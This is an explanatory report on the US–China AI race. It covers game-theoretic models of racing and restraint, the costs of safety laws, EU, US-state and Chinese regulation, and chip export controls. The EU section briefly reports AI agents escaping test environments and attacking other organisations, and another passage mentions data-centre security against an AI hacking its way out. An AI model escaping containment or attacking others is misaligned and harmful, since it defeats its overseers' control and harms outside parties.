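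Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the hazard is higher and firms are more patient. When the hazard never exceeds the second cutoff, two firms tied at the safety threshold can sustain permanent pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing, provided that each always prefers joint pacing to joint racing. Delay can make later restraint harder, because once capability is far above the threshold, the leader loses too much by waiting for safety to catch up and races even under the pacing profile.

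### Why the follower keeps racing

A follower races even when both firms are heading towards restraint. In this model, only the most capable system creates danger, so catching up raises the follower's profits without adding to the risk. Catching up quickly also helps to persuade the leader to wait, because if the follower were slow, the leader would have to wait longer and might prefer to keep racing.

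So a rival that speeds up during a pause may still be willing to show restraint. The test is whether it slows down once it catches up, and the leader has to give up its lead before it can find out.

People also seem to take more risks when they are behind, though the evidence is weaker than the main experiment's title suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff, which was 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe.

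The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after the fifth had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied split it. A winner or tied player could then lose all its earnings in a setback. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

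The researchers registered two predictions before the experiment, and both failed. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90 percent did not play Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60 percent, and participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their rivals. When a participant had just played Safe and the pair were level, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). When both had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were also about a third higher for each step the participant was behind (coefficient −0.296 per step *ahead*, *p* = 0.048). Without a control for each participant's first choice, this position coefficient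 shrank to −0.238 and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.113). The position coefficient also changed sign when the participant had just played Unsafe and the rival Safe.

So the response to a rival's last move looks more reliable than the effect of falling behind. Neither result shows cause and effect, because each choice depended on everything earlier in the game. The risk was also private, because a careless winner could lose its own earnings but couldn't harm its rival. The experiment therefore offers some evidence about how people behave under competitive pressure, but it can't show how they, let alone governments, would respond to a shared catastrophe.

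### What rivals can see

A threat to race in response works only if each side can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a model internally and deploying it. During the delay, a firm can race in secret while its rival keeps pacing. By the time the rival notices, the firm has a lead equal to the delay multiplied by 1 − *g*, which the rival can't undo by racing too.

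With the values above and a discount rate of 0.10, the paper's formula puts the longest delay that pacing can survive at zero for a hazard of 0.02, about 4.8 periods for 0.03 and 12.5 periods for 0.04. From 0.05 upwards, pacing can survive any delay because the danger alone deters cheating. Between the cutoffs, a firm gains from being able to prove what it is doing internally. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators in laboratories. One such evaluator is METR, which measures AI capabilities. States would find this kind of arrangement much harder to set up, which is why verification is so important to agreements between them.

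This seems to conflict with Armstrong and his co-authors' earlier finding that knowing a rival's capability made a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that the result depends on how decisive a lead is. They model two states that trade safety against speed, as in the earlier model, but add luck. Their measure of decisiveness, *m*, is the inverse of σ in Roussel and colleagues' model. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73 percent when it is 5 and 98 percent when it is 20.

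When both states' capabilities are published, the states compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but cut their precautions if they turn out to be close. The second effect is larger only when races are highly decisive. In other races, public knowledge is safer than each state knowing only its own capability. Armstrong and his co-authors model the extreme case, in which the higher score always wins. Published estimates of China's lag are therefore dangerous mainly if a lead of a few months would settle the contest.

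Not knowing how far a rival has got can also start an unnecessary race. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, which went ahead partly because the United States didn't know how much progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

The two papers are compatible because they study different kinds of knowledge. In one model, states learn about capability before they make their one choice of precautions, whereas in the other, firms learn about it during the race, early enough to respond to each other.

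### What one laboratory achieves alone

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between one developer slowing down and all of them doing so. Three laboratories each choose a fixed share of their compute for research that makes models more capable. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that finishes a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

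When the laboratories race, they spend half their compute on this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The common rule that would maximise their joint value cuts the research share to 0.06 percent. They then take 69 months to finish, and the probability of catastrophe falls to about 6 percent. If every laboratory also spends 25 percent of its compute on safety, the probability is 53.6 percent when they race and 4.1 percent under a common rule. A common rule that may delay the finish by at most a year still leaves a 47 percent probability of catastrophe.

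The gap is so large because a laboratory and the industry weigh different gains and losses. Under the common rule, another month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percent, the monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3 percent. It bears only a third of the loss that its speed creates, which raises the requirement to 0.75 percent, and the contest for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points.

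All three laboratories start with a research share of 50 percent. Gan then holds one of them to a lower share and lets the other two respond.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Research share its rivals choose | Catastrophe if one laboratory slows | Catastrophe if all adopt the same share | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
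| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down in every row, so restraint is a weak strategic complement here. Restraint by one of the three laboratories achieves a little under a third of the benefit of a common rule. In the first row, that laboratory almost abandons the race, yet the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent.

Rivals could also respond by speeding up. For small changes from an even race, they slow down only if the prize is large compared with what each laboratory keeps without winning. With three laboratories, the prize must be more than three times that amount. With two, any prize is enough, because extra speed improves a competitor's odds most when the race is even and helps less once the other has dropped back. This is mildly encouraging for a race between two countries, if the same payoffs apply to them.

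Making safety research more effective doesn't remove the incentive to race. If the research becomes 25 percent more productive, the probability of catastrophe at the original speed falls from 75 to 63 percent. But the laboratories respond by racing faster, which raises the probability to 66 percent. A safety rule that doesn't limit speed could lose some of its benefit in the same way.

These results depend on an assumed scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories use half their compute for research. The racing figures are therefore inputs, and only the comparison with other behaviour is a result. If the racing probability is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the racing probability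 is below about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce the assumed racing speed. Laboratories in the model also choose their research shares only once, so it shows how rivals adapt to restraint but not how they might punish or reward each other over time.

### More competitors and less compute

The risk of catastrophe depends on the number of competitors as well as their speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and makes catastrophe more likely. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway, as in the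 model from Abraham and colleagues.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can leave more room for safety work, so restricting compute can backfire. In University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda favours both reducing the number of competitors and giving more support to those that remain.

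This result is an indirect warning about export controls. With fewer chips, a Chinese developer might cut safety work before it cuts speed. But the result is about the resources available to every firm, whereas an export control takes compute from one side and may also put it further behind. The model doesn't show whether that one-sided change makes a race safer.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about commitment. They argue that if one firm can convincingly promise to move cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. Gan agrees that rivals slow down in the cases in the table, but finds that they slow far less than they would under a common rule. A government that expects its example to influence others therefore needs an estimate of how much they will slow down, as well as a reason to think they will.

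### From firms to states

The models of firms can't be applied directly to the United States and China. Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that their results might apply to competition between the two countries, but the firms in their model care only about profits. A government should also value its citizens' lives, which makes pacing more attractive.

Hostile states have more to gain from mutual restraint because joint progress is worth so little to them, but they can also remain stuck in a race over a wider range of hazards. If a rival's progress hurts a state almost as much as its own progress helps, β is close to α. With α at 0.10, β at 0.09 and *g* still at 0.5, pacing together beats racing together once the hazard exceeds 0.005, instead of 0.02, but racing remains an equilibrium up to 0.05.

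The assumption that only the leader creates danger is also less reliable for states. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the eventual loser affects safety too, and the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence grows. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Waiting for such a rival to catch up could therefore bring a second dangerous system into use.

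Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries directly. The follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops completely. Both figures are again assumptions from the AI Futures Project. To reproduce them in the model, the follower must initially get 81 percent of its progress from the leader's advances, which fits ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers depend heavily on following American ones. The follower gains less from those advances as the gap closes, so a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead in months suggests.

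How long the leader has before a follower catches up depends heavily on the follower's compute. A follower that is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of twelve if it has as much compute as the leader. Restricting the follower's access to chips could therefore give the leader longer to be careful, provided the restriction reduces the follower's compute.

If the follower keeps racing, a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk lowers the leader's own probability of catastrophe but raises the global probability. The ceiling slows the leader most towards the end of the takeoff period, when systems are most capable, which gives the follower time to catch up. Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's, so it is especially dangerous for the follower to reach that level of capability.

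## Safety rules adopted alone

The models so far represent caution as a single quantity. A real safety law imposes several duties, and some reduce a country's lead far more than others. The effects of paying for tests, holding back a finished AI model and limiting what developers may train therefore need separate estimates.

### What a rule costs in months

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that American AI safety bills cost too little to affect the race. He considers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. Under these, the largest developers must publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, report dangerous results to the government and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

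Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on budgets he estimates at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to repeat their work, which is at most 0.1 percent of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected GPT-6's training to cost. People at AI companies told him the full cost was nearer 1 percent, and he adds another 1 percent for likely future demands, such as outside audits. The combined 2 percent would reduce America's compute advantage from tenfold to about 9.8-fold.

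Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of one to two years. If every tenfold increase in compute produces the same amount of progress, a rule that raises training costs by a share *c* shortens the lead by log₁₀(1 + *c*) times one to two years. For *c* = 0.02, the logarithm is 0.0086 and the loss is three to six days. Alexander also says that chip smuggling cuts America's advantage in newly added compute from 31 times China's to ten times. By the same conversion, that shortens the lead by six to twelve months.

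Some of these inputs are weak. The training budget is a forecast, and the 1 percent comes from people he doesn't name. He also seems to overestimate how much time a compute advantage adds to the lead, because Chinese models are only about four to eight months behind despite a compute gap of ten or sixteen to one. But correcting that makes the delay from compliance even shorter. If a sixteenfold advantage is worth only six and a half months, a 2 percent cost takes less than two days off the lead.

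The conclusion also holds even if the cost estimate is fairly far off. At Alexander's original conversion, a rule that added 10 percent to the cost of training would cause a delay of 15 to 30 days. Ten such rules, a possibility he considers, would double the cost and cause a delay of 3.6 to 7.2 months, which is a serious loss. Smaller developers also pay proportionally more. The same $25 million is 5 percent of a $500 million training run and would delay it by one to two weeks, which is a good reason to exempt them.

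Delay is a bigger problem than money, and Alexander's method doesn't capture it well. The people who gave him the 1 percent figure said most of the burden came from complexity, staff and delay. If a regulator takes a month to approve a model, the developer can lose a month no matter how much compute it has.

How much that month shortens the lead depends on what the developer can do while it waits. If it can use the new model internally to write code and run experiments, its research continues, and only its customers and foreign developers who want to copy the model have to wait. But the company falls behind if it can't use the model before approval or needs the sales to pay for its next training run.

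Suppose the United States leads China by six months and passes a law with three provisions. Using Alexander's conversion, they cost:

| Provision | Calculation | Months lost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, audits and paperwork add 2 percent to training costs | 12 to 24 × log₁₀(1.02) | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Models wait two months for approval, but the developer would have spent one of them on its own tests | 2 − 1 | Up to 1 |
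| The largest training run may use only half the planned compute | 12 to 24 × log₁₀(2) | 3.6 to 7.2 |

The law sets America back little more than a month without the limit on training, but could set it back 4.7 to 8.4 months with the limit, perhaps the whole lead. If China loses half a month for every month America loses, because it has less American work to copy, the lead shrinks by 2.4 to 4.2 months instead.

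These costs also accumulate differently. A developer that releases every model a month late is still only a month late next year, unless work on each model has to wait for approval of the last. A fixed ceiling on compute costs more as time passes, because the rival's training runs keep growing. (Developers could spend some of the spare compute on finding better methods, so the real loss would probably be smaller than the formula implies.)

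Alexander thinks safety rules might lengthen America's lead over China. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and a data centre secure enough to stop a dangerous AI from hacking its way out is also harder for Chinese spies to hack into. Location tags on chips would help catch smugglers. The security argument is plausible, although a duty to report security practices is weaker than a duty to have good ones. Alexander concedes that stricter rules could slow America substantially, perhaps in the 2030s, when he expects China to have solved its chip shortage.

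### How developers respond

The estimates above assume that developers comply. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, summarising their paper in the journal *Theoretical Inquiries in Law*, treat regulation as a game in which a government makes a rule and each firm complies with it or evades it. The government then decides whether to enforce the rule harder or tolerate the evasion, and firms may leave the market.

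A firm that complies must also choose whether to do so everywhere. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, 20 of it in Europe, and obeying a new European rule costs 3. Building a separate European version would cost another 4, while applying the rule everywhere would lose 2 in sales outside Europe. The developer keeps 95 if it applies the rule everywhere, 93 if it builds a European version and 80 if it leaves Europe, so it chooses the first. If applying the rule everywhere lost 6 in sales instead of 2, the developer would build the European version. If obeying the rule cost 22 instead of 3, it would leave Europe.

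The Brussels effect occurs when a large market's rule spreads to other markets because firms prefer to make one product for all of them. Apple, for example, switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Lancieri and colleagues are less sure that this will happen with AI, because Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty.

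Requirements to test a model should spread more easily than limits on what users can do with it. A developer that tests a model for European regulators has also tested the model it sells in America, but an app store can remove an app in Europe and keep it everywhere else. Firms can easily obey the EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of people without their consent, without changing what they offer elsewhere. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

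A developer can move to escape rules that apply where it trains its models, but not rules that apply where it sells them. The evidence that safety rules drive firms away is thin. Abiri cites a survey in which 43 percent of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but the group that ran it also complained about shortages of capital and skilled staff. He also cites a 2023 report that OpenAI might leave the EU if regulations there were too harsh, but in 2026 the company was still there and was answering the EU's questions.

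Lobbying against a rule costs companies less than leaving the market, and when it succeeds, the rule changes for everyone. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. CCIA's president has since warned that some services may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

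Opponents of regulation got more of what they wanted in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act required schools, employers and other organisations that use AI to make decisions to check it for discrimination every year and to let people appeal those decisions. Alexander thinks laws like this could hurt America more than safety rules do, because they burden thousands of small organisations and China hopes to win by putting AI to use quickly. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the Act with a weaker law based on notices (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The timing suggests the lawsuits influenced the change but doesn't prove it.

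### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

Colorado's original law put duties on the organisations that use AI. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule can make the final product less safe if it applies only to the later companies in a supply chain.

In the simplest model, a general developer builds an AI system to a safety level *g*. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and raises its safety to *s*. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals *s*, and the two companies share it. The general developer's work costs *g*² and the specialist's costs (*s* − *g*)². If they split the revenue equally, each does best by adding 0.25 to the product's safety, which brings it to 0.5. Each company then makes a profit of 0.1875.

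Suppose a law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is below its current level. The general developer can now do nothing about safety and leave all the work to the specialist. The specialist complies because it still makes a tiny profit, about 0.005. The general developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

A fall of 0.01 is trivial, but by the same formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. A minimum of 0.38 reduces it by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum reduces safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

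Rules for both companies work much better. If the general developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have gained by investing more from the start, but neither could trust the other to do so.

The general developer cuts back on safety because the law forces its partner to fix a product that earns them both money. The United States and China build separate systems, so this result doesn't show that a weak American rule would make China less careful. An American law doesn't make American companies repair Chinese models, and Chinese developers don't share in American revenue. China might still take fewer precautions in response, but for the competitive reasons in the earlier models of races. The result applies more directly when a supply chain crosses a border. If a European company pays a Chinese developer for a model to adapt,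 a weak rule on the European company alone could lead the Chinese developer to do less safety work.

### Four ways that national rules can interact

Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes when many countries regulate AI and firms play the countries off against one another. The last column adds what each outcome would mean for a country that regulates first.

| Outcome | How it arises | Consequence for the country that regulates first |
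|---|---|---|
| Separate regimes | Countries regulate differently and tolerate some evasion | It bears its own costs, and its rule has little influence abroad |
| Harmonisation | Differences become so expensive that governments agree on common rules | Its competitors come to bear similar costs |
| One side's rules imposed | Firms adopt a large market's strict rule everywhere | Its rule also binds foreign firms that sell there |
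| Fragmentation | Countries insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Firms build separate products or leave |

Lancieri and co-authors expect some fragmentation, with countries going their own way on matters such as computing infrastructure and training data but cooperating where it benefits them. The full paper, *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), suggests that countries with similar interests might form clubs to harmonise their rules. It also warns that companies could bring about a worse kind of harmonisation by persuading every government to regulate lightly.

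Even the Brussels effect would only partly solve the problem of a rival state, because a Chinese company that sells only in China or works for the Chinese military doesn't have to follow European rules.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt by one side to impose its own rules. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff at the end of July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

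Developers have cooperated, at least formally. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in November that they had answered the first questions, about outside testing and monitoring after release. They also report incidents, but the Commission learned of some from the press. Virkkunen said companies sometimes don't know what their own AI agents are doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission then sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations.

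In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning to formally investigate both companies. The Act exempts some research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute how far it reaches.

The companies answered these questions because the Act gives the Commission the power to ask them. It is unknown whether the Act has also changed how they train or test models, but the escapes suggest that any improvement was insufficient. The Act hasn't led Washington to adopt similar rules. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg warns that the investigations could increase tensions.

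The EU has also postponed part of its own law. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had been looking for ways to reduce the burden on smaller companies, so worries about competitiveness probably played a part. The delay is a reason to doubt that a first mover will keep its rule long enough for others to follow, but it doesn't show that the EU was responding to any particular rival's action.

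### The American states

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to pass a law on the most advanced AI models. SB 315 aims to prevent disasters, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and targets models that bring in over $500 million a year, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, so it is too early to judge how developers behave under it.

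In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. But Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that six months later some states, including Illinois, were regulating more. A Utah legislator plans to reintroduce a bill that would require developers to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, much as the earlier laws do.

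The Illinois, New York and California laws are similar enough that some copying is likely. But Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, says the state acted because the federal government had done nothing meaningful. If he is right, Illinois might have passed its law even without the other two states' examples. States are also unlike rival countries, since Illinois doesn't lose a military or technological lead to New York by regulating first.

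The state laws may have influenced Congress too. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. That would make the federal law a minimum standard, which is a kind of harmonisation. But Trahan proposed this about two weeks after her party won majorities in both houses of Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and the election explains her proposal at least as well as the states' example does.

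There is no evidence here that any of these laws changed what China does. The White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that six American companies signed in September, doesn't bind Chinese developers either.

### China's own rules

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, before the EU adopted its Act or these American states passed their laws, so it wasn't matching them. Developers must register their algorithms, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Much of this concerns political content, so the rules don't show that China gives the risk of catastrophe the same weight it has in SB 315.

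China sometimes accepts delays. Abiri reports that security checks held back ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, for about six months. Some estimates put the entire American lead at six months, but the checks delayed the release of one early product, and Baidu could presumably keep working on it. Abiri says that most of the leading later models passed within weeks once the paperwork was standardised, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. The delays in a rule's first year may therefore be a poor guide to the delays it causes in the long run.

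China also softened the rules before they took effect. The final version dropped a general licensing requirement and an accuracy standard that developers couldn't realistically meet. Abiri attributes the changes to the race with America. This is a reasonable interpretation, but he calls the evidence on China more circumstantial than the American evidence because Chinese rule-making is less open. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage.

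China's rules don't seem to have made American officials more willing to regulate. In January 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, defended Trump's repeal of President Biden's AI order. He complained that the order had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not." By then, China's binding rules had been in force for 17 months. They differed from Biden's, so his complaint had some merit. But a country that hopes to lead by example needs its rival to notice the example and consider it relevant.

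### Whether restraint hands over the lead

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues that if every country reasons like Sacks, each will give up its safeguards for fear of the others, and all of them will end up in more danger. The opposing view is that a country that regulates alone falls behind. Vice President Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and OpenAI has warned that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake America by 2030.

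Abiri points to other industries to show that rules needn't slow developers much. A British scheme that lets financial companies test new products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent. In America, reforms that began in 1992 reduced the median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to 9.9. He accepts that bad rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

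These examples show that regulators can work faster, but not that they can regulate without causing delay. The British scheme was quicker than the regulator's usual process, but it still took time. The 9.9 months for drug reviews is longer than most estimates of America's lead over China in AI, so a similar review of each new model could use up the whole lead if developers had to stop work while they waited. The examples better support the conclusion that a rule's design matters a great deal. Abiri makes the same point, and the example with three provisions shows the effect in months.

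His argument that leads don't last has a similar weakness. Chinese developers match each American model within months, but by then the Americans usually have a better one. A country can therefore stay ahead for years, but it could lose its lead if it stopped for six months.

Short leads also reduce the benefit of a safety rule. Abiri warns that advanced models could help people build biological weapons. If an American rule stops one such model, but a Chinese developer releases an equally capable one six months later without safeguards, the rule has delayed the danger by six months. That delay could still justify a week or two of compliance work, especially if governments use the time to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. A limit on training that erased most of America's lead would be much harder to justify unless China accepted a similar limit.

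## How much compute export controls deny

Export controls are supposed to lengthen a country's lead, which a limit on training can use up. Their benefit depends on how much computing power they deny Chinese developers. That amount has risen and fallen since 2022 because the United States has closed some gaps in its rules and opened others.

### From the first controls to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Department of Commerce, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule covered advanced chips, the equipment for making them and computers containing them, as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. A chip needed a licence if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the links on two of its chips and legally sold the modified versions in China as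 the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS replaced its link speed test with a test of performance density, which is a chip's computing power divided by its area. The new rule also covered less capable chips and more countries, according to Mondaq. BIS measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Data centre chips needed a licence if their TPP was at least 4,800, or if it was lower but their performance density was high enough. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,400.

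BIS then targeted the parts and factories that Chinese chipmakers need. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes December 2024 rules on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. In January 2025 BIS told foundries to check more carefully whose chips they were making. The purpose was to prevent diversion to China, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025).

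The broadest rule, the AI diffusion framework, came out the same month. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers, with 18 close partners at the top and quotas for many others. It also controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but the Trump administration announced that month that it wouldn't enforce the framework. Industry and allied governments had protested against it.

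The Trump administration began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, which stopped sales, but said in July that it would grant them. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, although Beijing was by then discouraging purchases.

On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200 in return for a 25 percent payment. BIS had presumed it would refuse such licences. Since issuing a rule in January, it has considered each application for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips on its merits, as BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) explains. Tariffs on chips with the same performance rose at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*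 (2026).

The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 and more than six times that of the H20. But Federal Register (2026) caps total shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. It also bars sales that divert foundry capacity from American orders, and requires buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

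### Why a limit on sales leaves computing power available

The computing power a developer uses depends on how many chips it runs, how fast they are and how long it runs them, not on who owns them. Ten thousand H100s in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents for a year can do the same calculations as ten thousand in Shanghai, apart from small delays in sending data. Controlling only sales can therefore change where the chips are located without reducing the compute that Chinese developers use.

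Chinese companies seem to have kept some access to advanced American chips by renting them in Southeast Asia. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the leading importers of these chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The October 2023 rule restricted shipments to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't mention renting. Import figures can't show how much of the growth served Chinese customers, since American companies also build data centres in the region.

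BIS had also told cloud companies that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the customer received no chip, software or technology. In May 2025 it warned that training models for Chinese companies could indicate a prohibited military or weapons use, but it did not impose a general ban on renting.

The withdrawal of the diffusion framework created a separate gap for chips shipped to Chinese companies' operations outside China. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department said it would enforce licence requirements on those shipments. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that a single anonymous supply-chain source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had moved through the gap. Nvidia, however, said the department had already told it by letter that it needed licences. The guidance didn't require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's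 *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

For the United States, one advantage of renting compute to Chinese companies over selling them chips is that a provider can cut off a customer at short notice, while a chip already in China keeps working for years. A government that expects to need more leverage later might therefore prefer to allow renting, provided it can see who the customers are. But a company that is cut off keeps the models it has already trained.

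### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The latest rule is an attempt to control renting directly. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It took effect on 19 November, and public comments are open until 19 January 2027.

Suppliers worldwide now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported that the main training of V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would take 760 chips of the same speed about five months. V3 dates from December 2024, and leading developers now use far more compute, so the threshold leaves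 room for moderate work but little for training a new frontier model.

Several provisions deal with ways in which a simple threshold could fail:

- Data centres that pool their computing power count as one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).
- The limit covers indirect customers, including a non-Chinese company that rents compute to train models for a Chinese one.
- If a data centre later starts using its chips for restricted customers, it needs permission then, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes.
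- A supplier must obtain information about the data centre's customers, and a refusal to provide it counts as a warning sign.

Data centres that already serve restricted customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. Compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, is exempt if the parties file a report.

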